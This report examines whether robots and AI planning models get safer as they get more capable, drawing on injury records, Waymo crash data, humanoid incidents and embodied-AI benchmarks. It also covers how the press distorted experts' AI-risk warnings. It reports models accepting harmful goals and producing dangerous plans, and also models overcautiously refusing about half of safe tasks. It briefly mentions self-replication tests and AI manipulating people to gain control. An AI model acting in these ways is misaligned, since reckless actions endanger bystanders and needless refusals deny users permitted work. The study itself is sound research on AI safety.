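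The researchers classed 815 claims, 76% of the total, as collaborative. They counted ordinary jobs such as welding and material handling, which caged robots also commonly do. They could confirm that the robot had no cage in only 336 claims, so at least 479 of the 815 involved either a caged robot or one whose surroundings they could not determine. The 76% figure is therefore mainly evidence that people get hurt while working with robots, and much weaker evidence about whether removing the cage makes injuries more likely.

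### Why a count is not a rate

Suresh and colleagues could not calculate a claim rate because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some employers. If the number of robots in Ohio doubled while claims fell by 51%, claims per robot fell by about 75%. But if the number of people working near robots halved over the same period, claims per worker hardly changed.

The researchers think safety standards may have contributed to the decline. This is plausible because several important standards appeared during those years, but a shrinking factory workforce would also have lowered the count.

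Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Lee and colleagues say that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries and ask whether its companies assess risks properly. They may be right to ask, but South Korea has unusually many robots per worker, so it would have many accidents even if each robot were as safe as one elsewhere.

Even a detailed breakdown of accidents can't replace a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, without using mileage. If collisions at junctions made up 40% of human crashes but only 20% of driverless ones, driverless cars might crash less at junctions or more everywhere else. The method cannot show which cars crash more often, a limitation stated in the paper.

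### Robots and work pace at Amazon

Warehouses allow a more direct comparison because some use robots and others do similar work without them. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* describes a study of Amazon warehouses by Brad Greenwood, Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries than those without, but 77% more minor injuries. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, caused workers to miss work. Minor ones, such as sprains and repetitive-motion problems, often led to lighter duties but no missed days.

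Robots took over much of the heavy lifting and long-distance walking, which explains the fall in severe injuries. To understand the rise in minor ones, the researchers read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People in the robotic warehouses found the work less exhausting but more repetitive, and some had to pick two to three times as many items in the same time. Minor injuries rose most sharply during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, which fits the idea that pace was responsible.

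Whether the robots reduced the total number of injuries depends on how common each kind was beforehand. A 40% fall in severe injuries offsets a 77% rise in minor ones only if severe injuries were at least 1.9 times as common as minor ones (0.77 ÷ 0.40). The total isn't a very good measure of harm, though, because a broken leg matters more than a mild sprain.

Counting minor injuries per item picked instead of per worker could even turn the increase into a decrease. If the 77% is an increase per worker and each worker picks twice as many items, minor injuries per item fell by about 11%. If each worker picks three times as many, they fell by 41%. A company interested in the cost of each parcel could call that an improvement, even though its workers would still have more minor injuries, such as sprains.

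A warehouse robot can therefore contribute to an injury without touching anyone. Its speed makes a higher target possible, but managers set the target and could lower it while keeping the robots. Amazon also chose which warehouses to automate, so some of the difference may come from the buildings or the staff. The study is still good evidence that robots can reduce one kind of harm at work while increasing another.

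### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Self-driving taxis are a better test of whether autonomy itself is dangerous. A car can hit someone just as hard whether a person or a computer is driving, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of the driver.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, it reports 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

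Waymo's safety researchers have also published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first 56.7 million rider-only miles, through January 2025. The largest improvement was at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The researchers divided crashes into 11 types and found no statistically significant increase in any of them.

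They built the human benchmark in several steps:

1. They took police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from state records, using only the areas where Waymo operates.
2. They kept passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, and left out freeways.
3. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes.
4. They raised the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

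They also counted vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Every crash a Waymo car has is counted against that car's own miles, so counting the human collision only once would make human drivers look twice as safe as they are in the comparison.

The correction for unreported crashes favours Waymo by raising the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles. Without it, Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate.

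The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). The cities in the comparison get little or no snow. Waymo's researchers cannot adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the results don't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The cars can also request guidance from a remote human in unusual situations, so the record is for a system that has some human help.

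Quartz reports two further criticisms, that the cars use only roads mapped in advance and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The reliance on mapped roads supports Barez's doubts about treating self-driving cars as a model for household robots. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, is now a good answer to the second criticism. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It also had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

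The 68% figure depends more on judgement than the 81% figure does. Companies have to report even minor bumps involving self-driving cars, so the institute's researchers decided which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They kept 22% of 736 crashes. If they had kept twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the company's advantage would have shrunk to 37%. The result also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

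Waymo's record is strong evidence against a simple rule that more autonomy means more harm. The cars are heavy and fast, and they drive themselves among untrained members of the public, yet they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But driving is already fairly dangerous when people do it, whereas a humanoid dancing in a shopping centre replaces a human dancer, who rarely injures spectators. Evidence that autonomy can be safe on mapped streets is therefore not enough to show that a walking robot will be safe in a crowd.

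### How certain a rate can be

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of about 95%. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones, or 0.011 actual crashes per million miles.

With only three crashes, chance could easily have made the count one or six. The usual method for calculating a range for rare, independent events, which Waymo also uses, is based on the Poisson distribution. The lower limit is 0.62 crashes, the average at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is 8.77, the average at which three or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing both by 271.3 million miles gives a range of 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles.

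Even the upper limit is about 15% of the human benchmark, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. But the count may be incomplete, because Waymo records a crash as "unknown" in this category when it cannot get the police report in time. If three such crashes turned out to be serious, the total would be six and the upper limit would rise to 0.048, still less than a quarter of the human rate.

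Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare them. A single death is also hard to interpret. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo car in the Phoenix area and falling into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off.

### Humanoids that have hurt people

No comparable figures exist for humanoids, and most of what the public knows comes from videos and news reports. The worst recent case was at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, China, on 12 November 2025. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026) reports that a girl was visiting with her kindergarten class when a robot moved forward and kicked her in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. A museum official said the employee operating the robot by remote control had misjudged the safe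 distance.

The case became widely known only in August 2026, more than nine months later. The family said the children had been watching a performance. Local officials told reporters that the robot was in a test rehearsal for a show that had not yet opened, according to the Yangcheng Evening News (2026). The newspaper also reports that the company running the museum's exhibits had settled with the family. China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) adds that the operator was still in training.

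The other cases vary widely in how well they have been confirmed. The OECD's database has AI-generated entries on three of them: *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* and *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi*. *Martial arts tech fail*, from the Canadian investment magazine Mugglehead, gives more detail on the first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026), which has a named editor, collects five reports on a kick in Urumqi.

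| Date | Place | Machine | Who controlled it | Harm | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025, widely reported in August 2026 | Science museum, Xiangyang | Unitree humanoid | An employee with a remote control | A girl aged five lost four teeth and needed three stitches | Good: several outlets, with accounts from the family, museum and operating company |
| December 2025 | Motion test, China | Unitree G1 | The injured man, wearing a motion-capture suit | Painful kick to the groin | Fair: video and Mugglehead; the OECD entry is AI-generated |
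| February 2026 | Shopping centre, Chengdu | Humanoid about 1.6 metres tall, maker not given | Unclear; it left a preset path | An elderly spectator fell and had soft-tissue injuries | Fair: China Newsweek; the OECD entry is AI-generated |
| March 2026 | Shopping centre, Shaanxi | Dancing humanoid, maker not given | Unclear | An arm struck a child in the face | Weak: AI-generated OECD entry |
| 1 June 2026 | Amusement park, Urumqi | Probably a Unitree G1 | Unclear | Kick to a boy's abdomen, no serious injury | Fair: video, the mother's account and reports in the AI Incident Database |

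The robot in Xiangyang was able to knock out a child's teeth because it could kick at head height. But a person was steering it, and the children were standing within reach. A park manager, identified by a pseudonym, told China Newsweek that the site had no solid barrier, warning line or dedicated attendant. A fence would probably have prevented the injury without any change to the robot.

The Urumqi case looks similar. The robot was performing martial-arts moves with children close by and no barrier in front of them. Nobody has established why its kick hit a boy, but he would have been out of reach if he had been standing several metres away.

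The Chengdu case is less clear because the robot left its planned route and moved towards the crowd, which suggests a fault. There was no barrier there either, though only a sturdy one would have helped, since a rope would not have stopped a robot about as tall as a person.

In two of the cases, the robots seem to have had too little capability rather than too much. The Shaanxi robot reportedly failed to detect the child and kept dancing, so better sensing might have helped, and more distance would have. In the December test, the robot copied the man's movements after a delay. According to Mugglehead, the account that posted the video blamed the neural network that translated his movements. A faster system might have prevented the kick, and standing further away would have prevented it too.

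The robots' strength and agility seem to have made these injuries worse, while missing barriers left people within their reach. There is no evidence that an AI chose to attack a person in any of the five cases. The databases are not always reliable about whether a robot acted autonomously. An OECD entry, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, attributes the Xiangyang injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum blamed its human operator. Counting autonomous robot accidents from such entries would give the wrong number.

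Some frightening videos also involve no reported injury. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in May and kept kicking near the other performers.

### More accidents or more shows?

Humanoids are performing in public far more often, which could explain several reported injuries in a few months even if the robots are not becoming more dangerous. China Newsweek quotes an estimate that China's robot-rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and a forecast that it would pass 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows grew that fast and the risk at each one stayed the same, injuries would rise about tenfold. Prices have also fallen, and the park manager said that anyone who can afford a robot can start a business with it. His park uses trained operators and clears the crowd before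 large movements, but he said there was no common standard that others had to follow.

The data support few conclusions about the injury rate, as a rough calculation shows. The table lists three injuries from the first half of 2026. If only the robots in Omdia's count of 2025 shipments were in use, they accumulated about 6,500 robot-years in those six months. If IDC's higher count is right, and all the robots shipped in 2024 and in the first half of 2026 were also in use throughout, the total was about 21,000. That gives 1.4 to 4.6 known injuries per 10,000 robot-years.

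But the Xiangyang case took months to attract attention, even though a child lost four teeth, so many smaller injuries probably never reach the press. If only one in 100 does, the upper figure rises to 4.6 per 100 robot-years, more than 300 times the lower one. This range still doesn't account for the effect of chance on a count of only three. Robot-years also measure exposure poorly, because one robot may spend the whole year in a laboratory away from the public while another performs beside children every weekend.

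### Records that would answer the question

To calculate a useful injury rate per hour near people, operators of humanoids would have to log minor injuries as well as serious ones. They would also need to record the robot's model and software version, who or what was controlling it, and whether there was a barrier. Without the last two, nobody could tell whether a drop in injuries came from a safer model or from a change in control or barriers.

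Parts of this already have support. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the model number in injury reports, and Sanders and colleagues want more structured descriptions of accidents. Layne reported in 2023 that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots, which would end the reliance on keyword searches. Experts quoted by China Newsweek want accident reporting for robots in public places. Companies should also have to report exposure. The insurance institute could calculate a rate for Waymo's self-driving cars only because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and its competitors don't have to publish theirs.

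With such records, researchers could compare an older model with a more capable one doing the same work behind the same barriers. They could also compare one model with and without barriers, to tell apart the two explanations for the humanoid injuries.

This would not necessarily take long. Suppose the older model injures someone once in every 10,000 hours near people, and the newer one half as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 470,000 hours from each model. A thousand robots of each model, working near people eight hours a day, would produce that in about two months.

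## Whether AI models that direct robots become safer as they become abler

Researchers can study a robot's decisions before anyone is injured by giving its AI model a task, asking for a plan, and checking whether the plan would hurt anyone. Several teams have done this with models of very different ability, so their results can be used to compare how well the models plan with how safely they plan.

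In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks. Their main example is the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." A robot can obey by putting the knife on the table, where the child can reach it, or in a drawer that it then closes. The instruction is innocent, unlike the harmful requests that researchers have already got AI-directed robots to accept.

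### How DESPITE checks a plan

Each task gives the model a list of objects, the actions the robot can take, and facts about the scene, such as a child being near the table. A hidden rule classifies putting a knife on a table near a child as dangerous, and the model has to infer this itself. A program then checks step by step whether the model's plan reaches the goal and whether it breaks a hidden rule. The program always gives the same result for the same plan, whereas an AI judge may not.

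The dangers come from collections of household tasks, US hospital injury records and a database of social norms, so they include burns, spills and bad manners, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. An AI model wrote the tasks, and people reviewed every task that passed the automatic checks and rejected about a third.

The program can score planning ability by counting the workable plans. Safety awareness is harder to measure, because a weak model's plan often breaks down before it reaches the dangerous step. The program therefore treats each step as possible. If a plan puts the knife in a drawer that the robot forgot to open, the program treats the drawer as open and still checks for danger. That plan fails on planning ability but passes on safety awareness.

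### Planning improved much faster than safety awareness

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the tasks, chosen because they had proved difficult for a group of seven models. Eighteen of the 23 were open models, which anyone can download. Among these, planning ability ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but safety awareness ranged only from 38% to 57%.

The open models ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With each tenfold increase in size, planning ability rose by about 27 percentage points and safety awareness by only 4.5. If that trend continued, an open model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match the best proprietary model's safety awareness. That figure is not a forecast, but it suggests that increasing size alone is not a practical solution.

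Three proprietary models did much better. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting scored 81% for safety awareness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 74% and Gemini 3 Pro 72%. All three are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. But reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make a model score well on safety awareness. With reasoning switched on, the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp improved from 51% to 99% in planning ability, but only from 46% to 57% in safety awareness. Two Qwen3 models planned worse with reasoning than without it.

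Zhang and colleagues suspect that the high scores require both reasoning and the right training. They can't say which training, because the companies publish too little about it, and three models are not many to generalise from.

### How many plans work but are dangerous

The researchers found a simple relation between the scores:

safe plans ≈ planning ability × safety awareness

If a model finds a workable plan for half the tasks and avoids the danger in half, about a quarter of its plans will be both workable and safe. The rest of its workable plans are dangerous, so subtraction gives a second formula:

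dangerous plans ≈ planning ability × (1 − safety awareness)

This second formula is derived from the published relation. For Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, it gives 0.005 × 0.586, or about 0.3% of tasks. For the much larger Llama-3.1-405B it gives 0.525 × 0.480, or about 25%, and for GPT-5 it gives 0.995 × 0.186, or about 18.5%. The table compares these and three other results with the actual share of dangerous plans, which is the share of workable plans minus the share of safe ones.

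| Model | Planning ability | Safety awareness | Dangerous plans, calculated | Dangerous plans, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 25.2% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning off | 51.4% | 46.4% | 27.6% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning on | 99.3% | 56.9% | 42.8% | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 50.3% | 46.2% | 48.2% |
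| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 99.5% | 81.4% | 18.5% | 18.5% |

The danger can therefore rise with ability before it falls. The smallest model is almost harmless because hardly any of its plans work. As planning improves while safety awareness stays near 50%, the share of dangerous plans rises towards half. Once nearly every plan works, planning can hardly improve further, so any gain in safety awareness reduces the danger.

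A company's models may not reach the falling part of the curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned far better than Llama-3.1-405B but produced more dangerous plans. A model that always finds a workable plan needs a safety awareness above 69% to produce fewer dangerous plans than Llama-3.1-405B did, and only the three proprietary reasoning models exceeded that threshold.

The formula is also less impressive than its close fit suggests. It holds automatically for a model whose plans all work, because safety awareness is then by definition the same as the share of safe plans, and for a model whose plans all fail, because both sides of the equation are then zero. Only the models in between test the formula, and for them it predicts too many safe plans. For Llama-3.1-405B, it predicts that 27% of plans would be safe, but the true figure was 22%. This may be because a muddled plan can avoid a danger by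 leaving out the dangerous step. If so, the scores overstate the safety awareness of weak models, and safety awareness may have improved with ability somewhat more than it seems.

Whether abler models appear safer also depends on what one counts. For an owner who keeps asking until the robot succeeds, the relevant figure is the share of *workable* plans that are dangerous. That share was 59% for Llama-3.1-405B, 43% for DeepSeek with reasoning and 19% for GPT-5. By this measure the most capable models were generally safer, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's share was still 52%. The rise and fall appears only when one counts dangerous plans per task attempted.

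Some of the remaining danger is social, such as breaches of privacy, rather than physical. GPT-5 planned safely in 87% of the tasks with physical dangers but only 64% of those with social ones. If the question is whether robots will injure people, GPT-5's relevant failure rate is closer to 13% than to 18.5%.

### Too reckless or too cautious

DESPITE doesn't let a model refuse a task or ask a question, though doing so is often sensible. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added those options in *EmbodiSafety*, a test published in November. They gave models 1,092 tasks with a single picture and 540 longer tasks with two to eight pictures in order. The model could go ahead, go ahead under stated precautions, refuse, or ask for missing information. In the longer tasks it could also try to recover from a failure or hand over to a person.

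To get a decision fully right, a model had to choose the correct response, identify any hazard, and propose a suitable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting 56.1% of decisions fully right on single pictures and 61.5% on the longer tasks. Those scores are low, but most of its wrong choices would not have hurt anyone.

A model is too reckless if it goes ahead when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or handed over. It is too cautious if it does anything other than go ahead with a harmless task, such as slicing a cucumber on a clear board. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the harmful goals and was too reckless in fewer than 5% of the cases that called for caution. But it was too cautious in 49% of the safe single-picture tasks and 42% of the safe longer ones.

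Some models built specially for robots made the opposite mistake and accepted harmful goals, especially on longer tasks. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small model, accepted 25% of harmful goals when it saw one picture and 83.5% on the longer tasks. For Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, the share rose from 10% to 61%. Not all small models made this mistake. The even smaller RoboBrain2.0-3B was overcautious and restricted 96% of safe single-picture tasks.

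A robot that refused everything would never accept a harmful goal, so a low rate of accepting harmful goals is weak evidence of safety by itself. Cui and colleagues ran into this problem when they retrained a small general model, Qwen3.5-2B, on about 40,000 examples of safe decisions. On the longer tasks, the retrained model accepted none of the harmful goals, down from 78.5%, but it restricted 72% of the safe tasks, up from 10.5%.

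Too much caution can also be harmful. A care robot that won't bring a patient water is not safe in any useful sense, and owners may switch off a safeguard that blocks half of their requests.

It can be hard to tell whether a newer model is safer, as with two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra restricted fewer safe tasks than the older GPT-5.5 (26% compared with 37% on the longer tasks), but it wrongly went ahead in 7.0% of the cases that called for caution, up from 1.8%. Whether the newer model is an improvement depends on how bad the resulting accidents would be.

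### Recognising a danger and acting on it

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what models know about danger from what they do about it. Its benchmark, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV 2.0, uses short written scenes and generated videos based on hospital injury reports. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, its severity, and whether a proposed action would reduce the risk.

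The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the likely injury in written scenes 92% of the time on average. They were worse at judging the effect of an action, where the top score was 74%. They also did worse on video, where GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower than in text and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower.

Another part of the benchmark gives the model a robot's physical limits. For example, a prompt might include a picture and a lifting limit of 10 kilograms per arm, and the model must point to objects the robot can lift. Models broke such limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Extra reasoning time generally reduced violations. After the team retrained one of its own models on just 200 examples, that model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models. This is encouraging, but training a model to respect weight limits may not teach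 it to avoid other dangers, such as leaving knives within reach of children.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between recognising danger and avoiding it. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99% of unsafe single actions, such as wiping a hot stove burner. When it planned whole household tasks in a text simulator, it completed only 78% of them safely, and the other eight models each completed less than 65% safely.

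Part of that gap may arise because small failure rates add up across many hazards. The scenes contained 12 hazards on average. If a model avoids each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it avoids all 12 only 78% of the time (0.98¹²). A model that rarely fails on any single hazard can therefore still fail often on a long job.

DESPITE, EmbodiSafety and ASIMOV 2.0 all found that general ability does not ensure safe decisions, and that even the best models tested were far from reliable. They also give some support to the hope that abler models are safer, since the top proprietary models did better than the open ones in DESPITE and EmbodiSafety, and larger models mostly beat smaller ones in ASIMOV 2.0. So ability and safety tend to go together, but loosely, and training seems to matter a great deal.

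Tests give conflicting results on whether the best models are too reckless or too cautious, partly because DESPITE requires a model to act and so cannot measure excessive caution.

### What these tests leave out

Some of the models tested are already old. DESPITE appeared in April 2026, but its proprietary models date from November 2025 or earlier, and ASIMOV 2.0 tested models from September 2025. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's newer robot model is better than its predecessor at following safety instructions and detecting people. The newer model stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. However, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the technical summary for users, forbids using the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage, which seems to rule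 out much ordinary housework.

The scenes are also artificial. DESPITE includes a written statement that a child is near the table, while a real robot would have to notice the child. EmbodiSafety and the video part of ASIMOV 2.0 use generated footage because filming real accidents would be dangerous. Real rooms also contain many distractions. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its safety awareness fell by 24 percentage points.

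For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues consider their failure rates a lower bound for real robots. That is plausible for bad decisions but not for injuries, because a robot has protections besides its planner. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. A force limit might reduce a badly planned movement to a harmless bump, but it would not stop a robot from gently putting a knife down within a child's reach.

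The percentages also don't apply to everyday work, because every DESPITE task contains a danger. If one household instruction in 1,000 contained a hidden danger as difficult as these, a robot that planned like GPT-5 would produce a dangerous plan about once in 5,400 instructions. At 100 instructions a day, that is about once every eight weeks, and many of those plans might injure nobody. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and a measured one would be very useful.

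*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a newer DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's controls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when unsure. These tests are closer to how a robot works, but a model could pass them and still misjudge a situation in a real kitchen.

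### A physical trial

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a real trial so far, gave six leading models control of a robot arm for 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%, but these include potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

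They then added a separate, faster model as a safety layer to review the task and each action against the camera images. Harm rates fell for all six models, and four did no harm on the physical robot. This supports Barez's view that a robot's safety should not depend on its main AI being right, though the reviewer is also an AI that can make mistakes.

When directing the physical robot, some models also became too cautious around people, even though they had worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes. Results from simulation may therefore not carry over to physical robots.

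Thirteen tasks are too few to establish that a robot is safe. Even if a robot did each of them once without harm, its true harm rate could be as high as about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. Tests of a fixed arm at a table also can't show what happens when a robot walks around a home.

A better trial would keep the robot, its motor control and its force limits the same and change only the model. It would compare several generations of models from the same company, so that ability varied while the company's approach stayed fairly similar. The robot would work in furnished rooms that its developers had never seen, with child-sized dummies in place of children. Researchers would run each model with the low-level safeguards on and off, to count the bad decisions the safeguards catch.

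Every dangerous task would need a harmless version, such as putting down a knife when nobody else is home. Observers who did not know which model was controlling the robot would record collisions, hazards left behind and jobs not done. If one model caused harm in 18.5% of dangerous tasks and its successor in half as many, researchers would need about 215 dangerous tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is many more than 13, but a laboratory that ran 20 a day could test each model in 11 days.

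If a robot did less harm with each new generation of models while still doing the harmless jobs, that would be strong evidence that more capable models make robots safer. If harm fell only because the robot also left the harmless jobs undone, the newer models would just be more cautious in general.

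## What happens to a warning on its way from expert to headline

Newspaper readers see a headline, and few look at an injury database or a robot benchmark. The journalist who wrote the story has often taken the warning from another news report. In most of the cases below, the warning changed before it reached the headline, so they show how distortion happens but not how often.

### David Dalrymple and the "rise of the machines"

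David Dalrymple runs a research programme at ARIA, a British agency that is publicly funded but independent of the government. He works on safeguards for AI in infrastructure such as energy networks. In early January 2026 he gave the Guardian an interview, which Mint's *'We will be outcompeted'* quotes at length. He said people should be concerned about systems that can do everything humans do "to get things done in the world, but better", and that such systems would outcompete humans in the areas humans must dominate to keep control of their civilisation.

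Dalrymple qualified several of his claims. He said the world "may not have time" to get ahead of the risks. He said it was "not science fiction" to project that within five years machines will do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people. He doubted that scientists would learn to make these systems reliable in time, but thought they might limit the damage. He also said the progress "could actually be good", but considered it very high risk. He does not mention robots in any passage Mint quotes.

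On 6 January the Daily Star ran the story as "UNPREPAIRED", with the line "Rise of the machines in 5yrs, expert warns". According to its opening sentence, a "top boffin" had warned that the world "may not have time" to protect humanity from "Terminator-style AI". Dalrymple did say that the world may not have time, but the Terminator comparison was not his. The five years and the machines come from his forecast about who will do most economic work, but "Rise of the machines", the subtitle of the third *Terminator* film, made it read as a date for a revolt.

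The comparison has some basis, since Dalrymple, like the characters in the film, fears that people will lose control. But a reader of the Daily Star would probably imagine armed machines in 2031, while Dalrymple's words could equally describe companies handing more and more work to software because it is cheaper.

Other outlets changed single words. In NDTV's *AI Advancing Too Fast?*, Dalrymple tells the Guardian that people should be "concerned about the growing capability of the technology". In the Daily Star, they should be "worried". In Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert warns about the safety risks posed by AI* (2026), supplied by the agency BANG Bizarre, they should be "alarmed about the technology's expanding capabilities". This is so close to NDTV's wording that the rewriter may have been looking for synonyms to avoid copying. "Expanding" is a harmless substitute for "growing", but "alarmed"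 is much stronger than "concerned". The Gleaner filed the story under "Stranger than Fiction", although it also printed Dalrymple's own milder words right after the sentence with "alarmed".

Storyboard18 dropped the "may" from its headline, *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), while Mint and NDTV kept it in theirs. NDTV also kept the remark that progress could be good. It added that two leading models had succeeded more than 60% of the time in the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, and that the institute thought a worst case unlikely in everyday conditions. So journalists working second-hand from the same interview could still report it fairly.

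### How Roman Yampolskiy's view became a robot prophecy

Many stories about Yampolskiy go back to a 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Fridman introduced him as someone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at "99.99 and many more nines percent". He then asked Yampolskiy for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy human civilisation. Yampolskiy asked over what period, and Fridman suggested a hundred years.

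Yampolskiy replied with a question instead of a number, asking what the chances were of writing the most complex software ever without a bug on the first try and then keeping it bug-free for a century. His view was also conditional on people creating a general superintelligence. In some of the bad outcomes he listed, everyone stays alive but is no longer in charge, "like animals in a zoo".

The press reported the host's figure and hundred-year timeframe as the researcher's own estimate. Altchek's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* attributed the figure to him, as did The Asia Business Daily's *99.9% Chance of Human Extinction Within 100 Years*. This was probably fair to him, since Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also attributes an estimate of 99% or more to him, and he did not object to Fridman's introduction. But the figure makes an argument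 by analogy look like the result of a calculation.

The podcast was news again more than two years later, in October 2026. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia robotjai hamarosan eltörlik az emberiséget a Föld színéről* (2026), a Hungarian article that credits the Daily Star, has a headline saying that AI's robots will soon wipe humanity off the face of the Earth. The headline puts this prediction in quotation marks, but the quotation does not appear in the article. The headline also replaces the hundred years with "soon", although the article gives the correct figure further down. The article does not give the podcast's date.

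The robots are an odd addition, because Fridman said on the podcast that he thought it would be much easier for an AI to manipulate people than to take over the minds of robots. Yampolskiy agreed that manipulation would be enough to "bootstrap the whole process".

The rest of Origo's article is fairly balanced. It reports that Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two prominent AI researchers, reject talk of an apocalypse, and quotes Katja Grace's remark that experts mostly disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 20%. But Origo exaggerates the reassuring evidence too, by presenting the median answer in Grace's survey, 5%, as a finding about the actual chance of extinction.

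Yampolskiy also gave the Daily Star an interview in 2026, and the Serbian tabloid Kurir retold it more cautiously. In its headline, Kurir asked what happens if AI realises that people are in its way, and warned that the most dangerous moment is still to come. In the article, it explained that this is an assessment of risk and depends on how AI develops. It told readers not to treat the claim that AI will soon destroy humanity as fact, and called the robot army seen in films a common misunderstanding.

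Kurir's readers therefore got a better picture of the debate than Origo's headline offered, but a worse one of Yampolskiy, because the article's qualifications made him seem far less certain than he is. Kurir does not quote him directly, so readers could not tell which of the cautious sentences were his and which were the journalist's.

Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026) reports on a talk he gave in Seoul in September. In it, he recommends narrow AI tools for specific problems, such as working out how proteins fold, and says they could bring many of AI's benefits, a view of his that rarely makes headlines. The article also quotes, without bringing in robots, his blunt answer to whether people control today's AI agents: "No, we're not."

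### LADbible's robot army

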